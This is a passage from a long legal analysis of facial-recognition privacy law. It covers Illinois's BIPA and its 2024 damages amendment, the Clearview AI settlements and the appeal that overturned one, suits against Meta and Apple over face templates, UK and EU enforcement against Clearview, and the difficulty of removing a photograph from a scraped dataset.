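That objection is much stronger against a rule on all public information than against a rule on measuring faces. A reporter who publishes the wedding photograph is saying something, and so is a friend who posts it. A law can stop a company from turning the guest's face into a template without taking away anyone's right to show, describe or discuss the picture. State lawmakers could combine Colorado's requirement that the person made the information public with California's rule on biometrics, and the exemption would still cover what people choose to publish about themselves. The guest would then have rights over the copy, but usually could not sue, because Virginia, Colorado and California leave nearly all enforcement to public officials.

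## Consent to measuring a face: lawsuits in the United States

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires companies to get a person's written consent before they measure that person's face, and it lets anyone whose rights a company has violated sue for a fixed sum. Most of the large American cases over pictures of faces rely on this law, including several against companies that took the pictures from the web.

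### Photographs and face scans

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) protects biometric identifiers, including fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry, but expressly excludes photographs. A friend can therefore post a wedding picture, and a company can copy it, without breaking this law. The company breaks it if its software then scans a guest's face without the guest's consent.

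To get valid consent, the company must first tell the guest in writing that it is collecting the scan, why, and how long it will keep the data. The guest must then sign a release, on paper or electronically. A legal representative can sign for someone who can't, such as a child. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and it may not sell the data even if the guest agrees.

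Lawmakers explained that people can replace a stolen Social Security number but not their biometrics. They had in mind finger scanners in grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias, where a customer can sign a consent form at the counter. A company that scrapes faces from the web doesn't meet people in person, so it can't get their consent this way.

Some companies argued that a second definition in the Act exempted them. The Act also protects "biometric information", meaning information based on an identifier and used to identify someone, unless it comes from something the Act excludes, such as a photograph. Google argued that a face template made from a photograph falls outside the law. In 2017 a federal judge in Chicago rejected that argument, because a scan of face geometry is an identifier in its own right and the Act doesn't require the person to be present for the scan. Google's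 reading would have let a company scan faces in web pictures without the consent that a shop would need to scan the same faces in person.

One of the people suing Google did not use its photo service. Someone else had photographed her with a phone that uploaded the pictures. She could still sue because BIPA protects "a person's or a customer's" identifiers, so people can rely on it without an account, a copyright or a contract. It is one of the few American laws that the wedding guest could use directly.

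People also don't have to show that they lost money or suffered distress to sue. The Illinois Supreme Court decided this in 2019 in a case about a theme park that took a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for his season pass. The Canadian mall shoppers had much more trouble suing, partly because the judges saw no sign of damage.

The Act does not apply to state and local government agencies, or to contractors while they are working for those agencies, so Illinois police can search for faces without anyone's consent. It also exempts many financial institutions and information collected from patients. Companies that make phones, glasses and social networks have tried to use both of these exemptions.

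### What 100 scans are worth

A person who wins can receive $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose, or their actual losses if those are higher. The court may also order the company to pay the person's legal fees and change its practices.

The Act allows these sums "for each violation", and for years it was unclear whether that meant each person or each scan. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Cothron v. White Castle*, a case about an employee who had to scan her finger at work, that a new claim arises every time a company collects or passes on the data. The court recognized that this could bankrupt companies but left the problem to lawmakers (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026).

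They did so in August 2024. Under the amended Act, a company that collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method commits one violation, however often it does it. For one person scanned 100 times, the most a court can award is:

| | Each scan counts (*Cothron*) | Each person counts (2024 amendment) |
|---|---|---|
| **Negligent** | 100 × $1,000 = $100,000 | $1,000 |
| **Reckless or intentional** | 100 × $5,000 = $500,000 | $5,000 |

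For 10,000 people, each scanned 100 times by a negligent company, the maximum falls from $1 billion to $10 million.

These limits apply to collecting the data. The amendment has a separate rule for passing it on, which counts one violation for each recipient. Under that wording, a negligent company that measured a face and gave the template to three customers could owe up to $4,000.

On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, decided in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that the amendment also applies to cases that were already under way when it passed. Trial judges had held that it covered only new cases. According to Sidley, the appeals court reasoned that lawmakers had changed only the section on damages, not the rules on what companies must do. Damages had always been at the judge's discretion, so nobody who sued had been entitled to a particular sum. All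 three judges agreed, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026).

JD Supra's *BIPA Bellwether* points out that the Illinois Supreme Court is the final authority on Illinois law and could still decide differently, though it would have to reject reasoning that the article describes as well supported.

The amendment helps employers much more than it helps scrapers. An employee may scan a finger several times a day for years, so counting people instead of scans greatly reduces the damages an employer could owe. A company that has scraped one picture each of a million Illinois residents faces the same maximum as before, $1 billion if it was negligent. The amendment does help a face search company that has found 100 pictures of the same person.

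### The ACLU's settlement with Clearview

Lawsuits against Clearview AI, the company that scrapes faces to run a search engine for police, began four days after the *New York Times* described it in January 2020. That May the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, sued in an Illinois state court under BIPA to change Clearview's practices rather than to win money.

The two sides settled on 11 May 2022. Clearview may never again give private parties anywhere in the country access to its database unless it complies with BIPA, which for a scraped database would mean getting written consent from everyone in it. Clearview also agreed to stop selling access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years, and to let Illinois residents opt out.

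The settlement allows Clearview to keep its database, continue scraping, and sell searches to government agencies outside Illinois. A wedding guest in Ohio is better protected from searches by a shop or a stalker, but not from searches by the police. Still, the ACLU used one state's law to get a nationwide limit on who can search for a face, and the later federal case has not achieved as much.

### A share in the company

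Other people had sued Clearview in federal courts, and a panel of judges sent eleven of these cases to Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman in Chicago. The class included everyone who had lived in the United States since July 2017 and whose face was in the database. According to *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois), that meant virtually anyone whose face had been on the internet.

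The first settlement talks, in 2022, failed because the plaintiffs wanted a large cash payment and Clearview couldn't afford one. The second round, in 2023, produced an unusual deal in which the class would get a payment equal to the value of 23% of Clearview when the company went public or someone bought it. A retired judge acting for the class could instead sell the right to this payment or, until the end of September 2027, demand 17% of the revenue that Clearview had earned since the settlement's approval.

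Clearview was valued at about $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth about $51.75 million. Class lawyers would take 39.1%, leaving roughly $31.5 million for people who filed claims. Clearview accepted no new limits on its business, and class members gave up their right to sue it over the same conduct.

Each claimant's payment depended on where they had lived. People from Illinois got ten shares, people from California, New York and Virginia got five, and everyone else got one. Suppose there are 100 claimants and $4,000 to divide among them:

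| Where the claimants lived | Claimants | Shares each | Total shares | Payment each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 20 | 10 | 200 | $100 |
| California, New York or Virginia | 30 | 5 | 150 | $50 |
| Any other state | 50 | 1 | 50 | $10 |

There are 400 shares, so each is worth $10. The people from other states are half of the claimants and get an eighth of the money.

The real payments might have been about eight times as large. If 100,000 people had claimed in the same proportions and the stake had kept its 2024 value, a share would have been worth about $79, and someone from Illinois would have received nearly $790, close to the $1,000 that BIPA allows for negligence.

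The payments would have been that large only because hardly anyone was expected to claim. Clearview does not know the names of the people in its database, so the settlement's administrator had to look for them with online advertisements. The administrator estimated that the advertisements reached about 70% of American adults, but expected only 65,000 to 125,000 valid claims, fewer than one for every 2,000 adults. Another 1,008 people asked to be left out and so kept the right to sue. People who did neither would have lost that right and received nothing, many of them without knowing that Clearview had their pictures.

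### Why the appeals court rejected the deal

Judge Coleman approved the settlement in March 2025. Two people from the rest of the country, represented by the consumer group Public Citizen, appealed. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia had also opposed the deal. On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit cancelled the approval because nobody had negotiated on behalf of the people who would get only one share.

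Every class member who had approved the settlement came from one of the four favoured states. Although they also belonged to the nationwide class, they would gain from giving it less. In the example above, if people from other states had got two shares instead of one, their payments would have risen from $10 to about $18, and those of the Illinois claimants would have fallen from $100 to about $89.

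The judges thought the split probably ranked the groups in the right order, since BIPA gives Illinois residents much stronger claims than anyone else has, and said equal shares would have been unfair to those residents. They did not call the split unfair, but they could not tell whether ten to one was the right ratio because the people with the smallest shares had no lawyer of their own in the talks.

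They were also troubled that all eight original class representatives had refused the deal. The lead lawyers had found four new people who accepted it. According to those lawyers, the original representatives' attorneys had proposed other plans, such as settling for a court order alone, bankrupting Clearview, or going after its customers.

The court rejected the other objections, including the complaint that the settlement did nothing to stop the scraping. The judges replied that a settlement is a compromise and that the class had little chance of winning a nationwide ban. Only Illinois residents had claims under BIPA, and the ACLU settlement already restricted Clearview there. Everyone else relied mainly on unjust enrichment, a rule against unfairly profiting at someone else's expense. That rule differs from state to state and usually leads to a payment of money rather than a ban.

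Objectors also argued that the class might never be paid. The judges accepted that a share in a start-up is always uncertain, but thought the alternative was probably bankruptcy, with little or nothing left for the class. But they wanted Judge Coleman to look at Clearview's revenue herself if the parties propose a similar deal, because she had not examined what the 17% would be worth.

The hardest objection to answer was moral. Public Citizen's *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation* argues that the settlement required people to "endorse the very activity that they alleged was unlawful", since their payments would grow as Clearview sold more searches. The judges called such criticisms thoughtful, but noted that the objectors had not identified any law that Clearview's present business clearly breaks. They mentioned a proposal to let uneasy class members sell their shares to other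 members, which would let some people avoid profiting but would not remove any faces from the database.

The objection is a good one, though it is unclear what a better settlement would have been. Clearview was unlikely to agree to give up the database it sells searches of, and a trial could have used up its money. Bankruptcy might not have protected the people pictured either, because the database would have been the company's most valuable asset and someone else could have bought it.

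The case is now back with Judge Coleman. The parties may negotiate a new settlement, which need not resemble the old one, or go to trial.

### Whether measuring a face is speech

Clearview's broadest defence is the First Amendment. The company argues that it finds photographs anyone may look at, sorts them and shows the results to the police, and that a law requiring consent for this restricts speech.

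A group of community organisers and activists tested this defence in California. They say the database exposes them to retaliation for campaigning against the police and the immigration authorities, according to Bloomberg Law (2025). They rely on the right of publicity and the state constitution's right to privacy, since California has no law like BIPA they could use.

In 2022, the trial court refused Clearview's request for early dismissal under a California law that protects people from lawsuits meant to silence them on public issues. Biometric Update's *Biometric data privacy complaint against Clearview proceeds after motions rejected* reports that Floyd Abrams, a First Amendment lawyer who represented Clearview, said the judge had at least agreed that collecting public data is lawful in California.

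The appeals court also refused, on 22 May 2025. The activists did not seem to dispute that sending search results to the police could count as speech. They objected to the earlier collecting, analysing and storing of their faces for profit. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI data harvesting not protected speech, says California appeals court* quotes their description of the speech as "a tail that cannot wag the dog".

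The judges found that Clearview's own purpose was commercial, regardless of how the police used its results. They also held it against the company that it gives its results in confidence and forbids customers to make them public, even in court, which weakens any claim that it contributes to public debate.

The ruling lets the case go on but does not decide whether Clearview invaded anyone's privacy. It is also unpublished, so other California courts generally can't rely on it.

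The judge in the ACLU's Illinois case had dealt with the defence more directly in 2021, accepting that making face templates has some First Amendment protection but holding that Illinois could still require consent. Her view is probably the better one, because if measuring a face had no protection at all, a state could forbid a newspaper to use software to identify a soldier in photographs of a massacre. BIPA has no exception for the press, so the newspaper would already need the soldier's written consent if the law applied to it.

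The newspaper example is the best argument for Clearview, but it supports an exception for journalists much more than it supports Clearview. The newspaper measures a few people's faces to publish something about them, while Clearview measures billions of faces so that a customer can look up any of them later.

### Suits over training

Someone who sues a developer for training on their picture faces problems that the Clearview plaintiffs did not have. A search of Clearview's database can show whose face is in it, but a developer may keep no record linking a picture to the finished model.

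Another problem is where a company's conduct took place. Longtime Illinois residents who had uploaded pictures of themselves to Flickr sued Microsoft and other companies that had obtained IBM's Diversity in Faces, a dataset of annotated Flickr faces. In October 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for Microsoft without a trial, finding that too little of what it did had happened in Illinois for the state's law to apply (*Vance v Microsoft*, 2022).

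The plaintiffs had a stronger position than the wedding guest because they had both appeared in the pictures and posted them. But a dataset can pass from one company to another, and each step after the upload, including the download, may take place in another state, so a law that protects residents of one state is hard to apply. The ruling left open whether Microsoft would have needed consent if it had downloaded the pictures in Chicago.

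Meta now faces similar claims about its own users' pictures. In September 2026, two parents and their children, from Illinois and California, sued the company over its unreleased face recognition software, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. They allege that Meta fed their Facebook and Instagram photographs to the software, called NameTag, without consent, as CINA Radio's *Meta Sued For Using Facebook, Instagram Photos To Train AI* (2026) reports. They want to represent people in Illinois, California and across the country.

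The complaint alleges that Meta extracted biometric data from Facebook and Instagram photos for a system meant for its smart glasses (Kimery, 2026, *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*). *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (The News International, 2026) reports that there were millions of photos.

No court has decided whether these allegations are true. If they are, people's family pictures helped build a product that could let a stranger wearing smart glasses recognise them. Under BIPA, the children could not have consented for themselves, so Meta would have needed a parent's signature.

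Facebook paid $650 million to settle a BIPA case over scanning its users' faces. The Seventh Circuit's opinion on Clearview also lists settlements of $100 million by Google, $92 million by TikTok and $35 million by Snap. Because they settled, none of these companies had to show at trial that it had consent.

In November 2026 Meta asked a federal judge in Illinois to dismiss a proposed class action over the use of Facebook and Instagram users' facial data to train AI. This may or may not be the case about the glasses. According to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*, two of Meta's arguments are that the people suing cannot show that it used their particular photographs, and that it is exempt from BIPA because it has a subsidiary that provides financial services.

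The first argument resembles Amazon's in the Ring doorbell case and is difficult to answer for the same reason. If judges require proof before the plaintiffs can see any company records, hardly anyone could sue over training, but if they require none, anyone with an account could sue on a guess. A sensible compromise would be to ask whether the plaintiffs' pictures were of a kind the company is known, or credibly alleged, to have used.

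Meta's second argument has some support in the Act, which exempts a financial institution "or an affiliate of a financial institution" that is subject to a federal law on financial privacy. Federal judges have dismissed BIPA cases against universities under this exemption because universities lend money to students. But universities make those loans themselves, while Meta relies on a subsidiary. If its argument succeeds, a large company could escape the Illinois law by owning a payments business, which lawmakers can hardly have intended.

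### When the company could have asked

Some software measures people's faces while they look into a camera, so the company could ask for consent first by adding one screen. Amazon's shopping app, for example, lets customers see how make-up or glasses would look on them. Illinois customers allege that the app scanned their faces without the consent required by the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, and a federal judge in Chicago let them sue as a class in 2024.

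In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit revived a similar case against an eyewear company. A lower court had dismissed it under the health care exemption, but the appeals judges thought it was too early to do so without more evidence, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*. The exemption makes sense for an eye test, but it is harder to see why somebody trying on frames at home should be treated as a patient.

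These customers at least know they are using a camera, and they can show that they used the tool. They have to argue about what the software measured and whether an exemption applies, but they avoid the disputes over whose images were used, and where, that make it hard to sue over a scraped dataset.

Apple's Photos app falls between the two kinds of case. A phone's owner takes pictures, and the app sorts them by who is in them. Rijo (2026) explains in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* that a neural network looks for faces and upper bodies in every photograph and cuts them out. The software then turns each face into a faceprint of 128 numbers, which it uses to group pictures of the same person.

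Apple agrees that it did not ask any Illinois user for written consent and had no written policy for destroying the faceprints. It says it needed neither, because it does not collect or possess any biometric data.

On 30 September 2026 Judge Nancy Rosenstengel rejected most of Apple's request to end the case. Apple encrypts the faceprints on its servers and says it can't read them, but the judge held that Apple still controls them because it can lock, move or delete them. She dismissed the claims that concerned only the cut-out pictures.

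The judge left the main questions for a trial, including whether Apple controls the faceprints that stay on people's devices, whether the faceprints can identify anyone, and whether they are "scans of face geometry" at all. She noted that the network that finds the faces does not map their coordinates.

That third question could matter well beyond Apple. The wording of the 2008 law fits older software, which measured distances between facial features. A neural network learns its own way to turn a face into numbers, and it may be impossible to tell which facial feature a given number describes. If a jury found that such numbers are not face geometry, other companies, including those that scrape photos, would surely make the same argument. That result would be odd, because the newer method identifies people much better than the old one.

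*Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit refused to hear Apple's appeal against letting the users sue as a class, and that the case could be worth up to $32.5 billion. That would be $5,000 each for 6.5 million people, and a court is unlikely to award anything close to it.

Samsung phone and tablet users lost a similar case. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld its dismissal because the users had not plausibly alleged that Samsung has their data, as Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit* reports. The two cases give companies a good reason to leave face templates on the owner's device and keep no copy, which is also better for privacy.

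As with doorbells, the owner's consent would not cover the other people the app measures, and the wedding guest may appear on dozens of other people's phones. A template that stays on a friend's phone is still much less dangerous than one in a search engine, because the friend already knows who the guest is.

### Outside Illinois

People in other states who sue over the use of their faces mostly have to rely on laws written for other purposes. In the Clearview case, Californians relied partly on a law against using someone's likeness commercially without consent, which allows at least $750 in damages. New Yorkers used a law on the unauthorised use of names and portraits, and Virginians used a similar law and one on computer crime. The Seventh Circuit agreed with Judge Coleman that these claims were "novel and untested", because none of the laws is aimed at biometric data.

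Because of these states' claims, their residents still received five shares for every one that everyone else received. The claims might be worth more if a court accepted that making a template from a picture uses the person's likeness. Such a ruling would also help the people suing Google over its Nest cameras.

In response to newer state privacy laws, Clearview has extended its opt-out to California, Virginia and other states, and has stopped doing business in some states. Legal concerns also keep Ring from offering its face recognition feature in Texas.

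New York, where Clearview has its headquarters, may go further. Its state senate passed a biometric privacy bill on 3 June 2026, and the Seventh Circuit thought the cancelled settlement would not have stopped people from suing under laws passed later. A national privacy bill is also before Congress. For now, an Illinois resident whose face a company scrapes and measures can claim $1,000 or more without proving any harm, while an Indiana resident would have to rely on a claim of unjust enrichment.

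## Enforcing privacy law against a company in another country

A privacy law helps people only if it covers the company that has their pictures and a regulator can enforce it against that company. The Canadian commissioners could investigate cameras in their own country's malls, but a company in New York can scrape pictures of people in Britain or Italy without an office in either country. The British or Italian regulator must then show that its law covers the scraping and enforce that law against a company based abroad. Clearview AI has resisted European regulators on both points since 2021.

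### Which foreign companies the GDPR covers

The GDPR covers organisations established in the EU. Under Article 3(2), it also covers an organisation based elsewhere if its use of personal data relates to offering goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU, or to monitoring their behaviour there. The UK GDPR applies the same tests to people in the UK.

Both tests depend on where the people are, but the Flickr users lost their claim against Microsoft under the Illinois law because of where the company had acted. Canadian courts apply a looser test of whether a company's activity has a real and substantial connection to Canada.

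A company that sells an image generator in Britain is clearly offering a service there, but this may not protect a wedding guest whose picture helped to train the generator and who has never used it. The Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the main British ruling on scraped faces, quotes an earlier case in which a judge assumed that the person whose data a company uses need not be its customer, provided the use relates to the offer. Nobody in that case argued otherwise. If the assumption is right, the guest could rely on UK law against an American developer that sells in Britain.

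Clearview sells searches to governments, so its case depended on the other test, monitoring, which the GDPR does not define. Recital 24, an explanatory passage, says to consider whether someone is tracked on the internet, including whether techniques that profile the person might later be used.

### The fine and the first reversal

On 18 May 2022 the UK regulator, the ICO, fined Clearview £7,552,800. It also ordered the company to stop collecting UK residents' data from the internet and to delete the data it already held, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO seeks to appeal data privacy decision on Clearview AI*. The regulator decided that Clearview had no lawful ground for using the data, had not told people about it, and had breached their rights to see it, have it erased and object to its use.

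Clearview had let some British clients try its service between June 2019 and March 2020, and they ran 721 searches. When the regulator fined it, Clearview had no office in the UK, and its clients were in countries such as the United States, Mexico, Brazil and Panama. It appealed, denying that it had broken the law and that the regulator had the power to fine it. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears such appeals first, began by considering whether the regulator had that power.

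Clearview's general counsel told the tribunal how the service works. At the time, the company was adding about 75 million images a day. With each image, it saves the web address, any text beside the picture, and the name and description of the social media profile it came from. Its own general crawler obeys robots.txt files that shut out search engines, but the programs that contractors run for the company do not.

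The tribunal decided what counts as behaviour by asking whether a description of the person needs a verb. "Tall with red hair" only identifies someone, while "dancing at a wedding in Leeds" describes something they did. By this standard, police who use Clearview to learn where suspects go and whom they know are monitoring behaviour. The tribunal did not think Clearview itself was monitoring behaviour, because turning faces into numbers and filing similar numbers together is "an automated, mathematical exercise". But it found that Clearview's work was connected closely enough to its clients' monitoring to meet the territorial test.

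The tribunal still ruled against the regulator on 17 October 2023. The GDPR does not apply to activities "outside the scope of Union law", and the tribunal thought this exclusion covered foreign police and security work and Clearview's part in it.

### Clearview's two main arguments

The ICO appealed to the Upper Tribunal, where three judges heard the case in June 2025. Clearview defended the exclusion on grounds of sovereignty. It argued that Britain cannot regulate the Mexican police, and that an order to remove pictures from Clearview's database would change a tool that foreign police use. Its barrister, Anya Proops, said this would amount to regulating foreign states indirectly. She described a police search request and Clearview's answer as "two sides of the same coin".

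On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal ruled for the regulator. It read the exclusion as covering only matters that EU members have kept under their own control, such as national security. Both sides had compared the EU to a members' club, and the tribunal thought it would be strange for a club's rules to deal with people who had never joined. International law already protects foreign states from the regulator, but Clearview is a private company. The tribunal also saw the police uploading a picture and Clearview searching for matches as separate tasks, no more merged than the two sides of any other electronic transaction.

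The sovereignty argument has some force, because a deletion order could make it harder for another country's police to find a murderer. It would be much stronger if the police had collected the pictures themselves, but Clearview copied them before any police force asked about them.

Clearview also argued that it monitors nobody, because its programs gather the pictures, nobody at the company looks at them, and it sorts them by facial similarity rather than by what people are doing. Proops argued that monitoring requires someone to analyse or examine the data.

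The judges accepted the regulator's comparison with a camera in a hotel lobby. The hotel is monitoring its guests even if nobody ever plays the recording, because it records them so that someone can look if needed. Sorting by person also counted against Clearview, since anyone who wants to follow people's behaviour would file the evidence that way. The judges described the material Clearview held on one American man, which included a musical performance at a particular time and place, a child who might be his, a gun tucked into his belt or pocket, and more than one police mugshot. Clearview had gathered and sorted all of it before any customer asked about him.

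The Upper Tribunal added that the regulator would have won even if Clearview itself did not monitor anyone, because Clearview's work related to its clients' monitoring. Clearview said it could not know what clients did with their results, but it had marketed the service as a way to learn about people as well as identify them.

The hotel comparison fits Clearview's finished database well, since the database combines pictures from different years and places and makes them available to customers at any time. The comparison is imperfect because a hotel films its guests, whereas Clearview copies pictures that other people have published, and a single published picture does not track the person in it.

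### Which other scrapers the ruling could cover

The judges relied heavily on Clearview's purpose. They noted European guidance that monitoring implies a company plans to use information about people's behaviour later. Someone who scrapes pictures to train an image generator usually has no such plan and does not sort them by person. The ruling therefore helps people in training datasets much less than people in face search engines. A foreign university that gives away a dataset containing British faces might not count as monitoring them, and might not be offering a service to anyone in Britain either.

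A broad reading of monitoring also carries a risk. If Britain can apply its law to a foreign company because people in Britain appear in the company's files, other governments can claim the same power. An authoritarian government could use such a law against exiles who collect photographs of its riot police. The GDPR makes allowances for journalism, but other countries' laws need not. Privacy International, the charity that joined the case on the regulator's side, concedes in *Clearview and the long arm of the law* that governments often regulate companies badly, and gives Britain's secret orders to Apple on encryption as an example. It still argues that democratic governments must be able to enforce laws that protect people's rights.

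### Finding the British faces

The Upper Tribunal decided only that the regulator had the power to act. It sent the case to a new First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the penalties should stand. That tribunal would face a practical problem with the deletion order. According to CPO Magazine, Clearview has said it has scraped so many billions of images that it cannot reasonably pick out people from Europe or any one country.

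A person's face does not show where they live, and the rest of the picture often doesn't either. Clearview searched three billion of its images in January 2022 and estimated that 2% carried data on where they were taken. That data shows only where the person was at the time, so a rule that deleted images taken in the UK would remove photos of American tourists at Buckingham Palace and keep photos of Londoners on holiday in Florida.

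But Clearview has tried something similar in Illinois. After settling a lawsuit there, it blocked pictures whose data placed them in the state. It also decided not to measure faces in pictures from servers with Illinois internet addresses or from websites with words such as "Chicago" in their addresses. It could do the same for Britain by excluding websites with addresses ending in .uk and social media profiles that mention a British town, since it already saves the text of those profiles. Such rules would miss many British people but would still remove many pictures.

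The judges did not treat the difficulty as a reason for the law not to apply. They agreed that a database of that size would inevitably include people in the UK, so the regulator did not have to produce named examples. Clearview argued that imposing the whole GDPR on a company with so little connection to Britain would be disproportionate. The judges answered that the GDPR sets no minimum connection, and that proportionality matters later, when a tribunal considers whether to impose a penalty and how large.

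To comply fully, Clearview might have to delete almost everything, because it cannot be sure which pictures show British residents. Clearview says a deletion order could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). One country's order could then put an American company out of business. However, Clearview chose to collect faces without finding out whose they were, and a rule that protects a company more the less it knows about the people in its files would be a poor one.

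Google avoided a similar problem in a dispute over people's right to have search results about them removed. The EU's Court of Justice allowed it to limit the removals to searches made within the EU. That compromise would not help people in Clearview's database, because the searches that concern them take place abroad.

### The Court of Appeal

Clearview got permission in December 2025 to take the case to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The court heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and does not appear to have ruled yet.

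*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) draws on Privacy International's written argument to explain the three issues in the appeal. Clearview denies that it monitors people in the UK and that its work relates to monitoring by its clients. It also argues that, even if its work does relate to its clients' monitoring, it falls outside UK law because those clients are foreign states. It does not claim state immunity for its own activities.

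Privacy International points out that this last argument matters only if Clearview first persuades the court that it does not monitor anyone itself. If the judges accept the hotel comparison, they can dismiss the appeal without deciding how far the law protects foreign police.

Even if the regulator won, it would not collect any money soon, because the new First-tier Tribunal would still have to hear Clearview's defence, more than four years after the fine.

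### The fines in the rest of Europe

On 27 May 2021 Privacy International and other campaign groups complained about Clearview to regulators in the UK, France, Italy, Greece and Austria. All five found its practices unlawful, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. The Austrian regulator imposed neither a fine nor a ban, as Biometric Update's *Clearview has a regulatory friend in Austria but a cold shoulder* reports. The Dutch regulator later imposed the largest fine.

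| Country | Date | Fine | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Italy** | 2022 | €20 million | Delete Italians' data |
| **Greece** | July 2022 | €20 million | Delete the data |
| **France** | October 2022 | €20 million, then €5.2 million | Stop collecting and using biometric data |
| **Netherlands** | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Ban on using Clearview in the country |

The Greek case began when Marina Zacharopoulou asked Clearview in March 2021 what data it held on her, according to Biometric Update's *Greek regulator fines Clearview €20M and orders biometric data deleted*. Her complaint alleged that the company had not respected her right to see that data. The €20 million fine was more than twice the Greek regulator's previous record of €9.25 million, according to IAPP's *Greek DPA imposes 20M euro fine on Clearview AI for unlawful processing*.

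Italy's regulator found that Clearview had broken the rules on transparency, on using data only for its original purpose and on how long to keep it. France's regulator gave the company two months to comply and threatened a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that. Clearview sent no proof that it had complied, so the French regulator demanded a further €5.2 million, covering 52 days (IAPP, *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*).

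Fortune (2024) reports that the Dutch regulator called Clearview's database illegal and warned companies working with Clearview that they could also face heavy fines. Yang's *Clearview AI faces major fine for illegal database use* reports that Jack Mulcaire, Clearview's chief legal officer, replied that the company does no business in the Netherlands or the EU and that the decision was unlawful.

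The fines in the table total €95.7 million. Clearview had paid none of this by April 2025, according to a joint investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) and Italy's IrpiMedia. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that Italians' data was still on the company's servers.

### Why the fines are hard to collect

A regulator can usually collect a fine from money that a company keeps or earns in the regulator's country. Clearview never fully launched its service in Europe, so regulators there have little to seize. The Italian regulator has tried to notify the company through the US Federal Trade Commission. Guido Scorza, a member of the Italian regulator's board, has suggested that an American judge might then order Clearview to comply, though he regrets that no international convention provides for this. He may be too hopeful,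 since American courts have traditionally refused to collect other countries' fines.

Clearview also had little reason to pay voluntarily. CPO Magazine cites estimates that put its annual revenue at $1 million to $5 million, so a single €20 million fine was at least four years' revenue. A smaller fine might have been easier to pay, but if Clearview planned to keep using Europeans' pictures, it would probably have expected more fines.

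On 28 October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb tried another approach, filing a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that Austrian law makes some breaches of the GDPR a crime, and that the executives could be personally liable and go to prison. PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* identifies the provision as Section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act. Despite that headline, noyb has only asked prosecutors to act, and they decide whether to bring charges.

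Holding managers personally liable could work where fines have failed, because a company can stay out of Europe more easily than its managers can. An executive facing charges would have to weigh the risk of travelling there for a holiday or a conference. But a conviction would require proof of what particular people did, and it would not by itself get any pictures deleted.

### What enforcement has changed

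Enforcement has probably helped keep Clearview out of European markets. The Dutch ban and warning are the clearest example, because a regulator can fine a customer in its own country much more easily than a company in New York. The effect of the British fine is harder to see, since trials there had ended two years earlier. Clearview also left the Canadian market during the investigation there.

Clearview has found buyers outside the Netherlands who have no reason to worry about a Dutch fine. Privacy International writes that the company has several contracts with the US immigration agency ICE, has expanded into Argentina and has tried to sell to schools.

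Clearview AI has kept collecting images. By the company's own count, reported in CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*, its database grew from more than 20 billion images in October 2022, the month of the French fine, to more than 60 billion by late 2025. These totals don't show how many of the new pictures are of Europeans. But the company says it cannot pick out Europeans, so it can hardly have stopped collecting their pictures unless it has started avoiding European websites.

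The regulators have therefore protected Europeans mainly from searches by their own police and companies. When a Greek tourist arrives in New York, an American border officer whose agency pays for Clearview could still search for the tourist's face among pictures that the Greek regulator ordered the company to delete in 2022.

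## Removing a picture after it has been collected

A regulator can order a company to delete pictures, and the people in them can also request deletion. Suppose the wedding guest learns that the friend's photograph is in CommonPool and wants it removed. Hong and colleagues trace such a picture from a website to a web archive, a table of web addresses, downloaded copies and a trained model. A different party controls each of these, so one request will not be enough.

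| Where the picture is | Who can remove it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| **The original web page** | The friend or the photo site | Copies on other websites and everything further along the chain |
| **The web archive** | The archive, such as Common Crawl | Tables that collectors have already made from it |
| **The table of addresses** | The dataset's makers | Older versions of the table and pictures already downloaded |
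| **Downloaded copies** | Each person who downloaded the dataset | Other people's copies and models trained on the picture |
| **A trained model** | The developer, usually by training it again | Copies of the old model on other people's computers |

A public archive may still have a copy of a picture after the original is taken down. Hong and colleagues searched the Wayback Machine, which keeps old versions of web pages, for 1,000 of the web addresses that no longer worked, and found records for 21.3% of them.

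The table's makers can publish a new version without the guest's row, but they cannot change the versions people have saved. Besides the address and caption, each row holds a hash, a short code computed from the image file. Anyone with the row can use the hash to check whether a picture found elsewhere is the same file, though they cannot reconstruct the picture from the hash.

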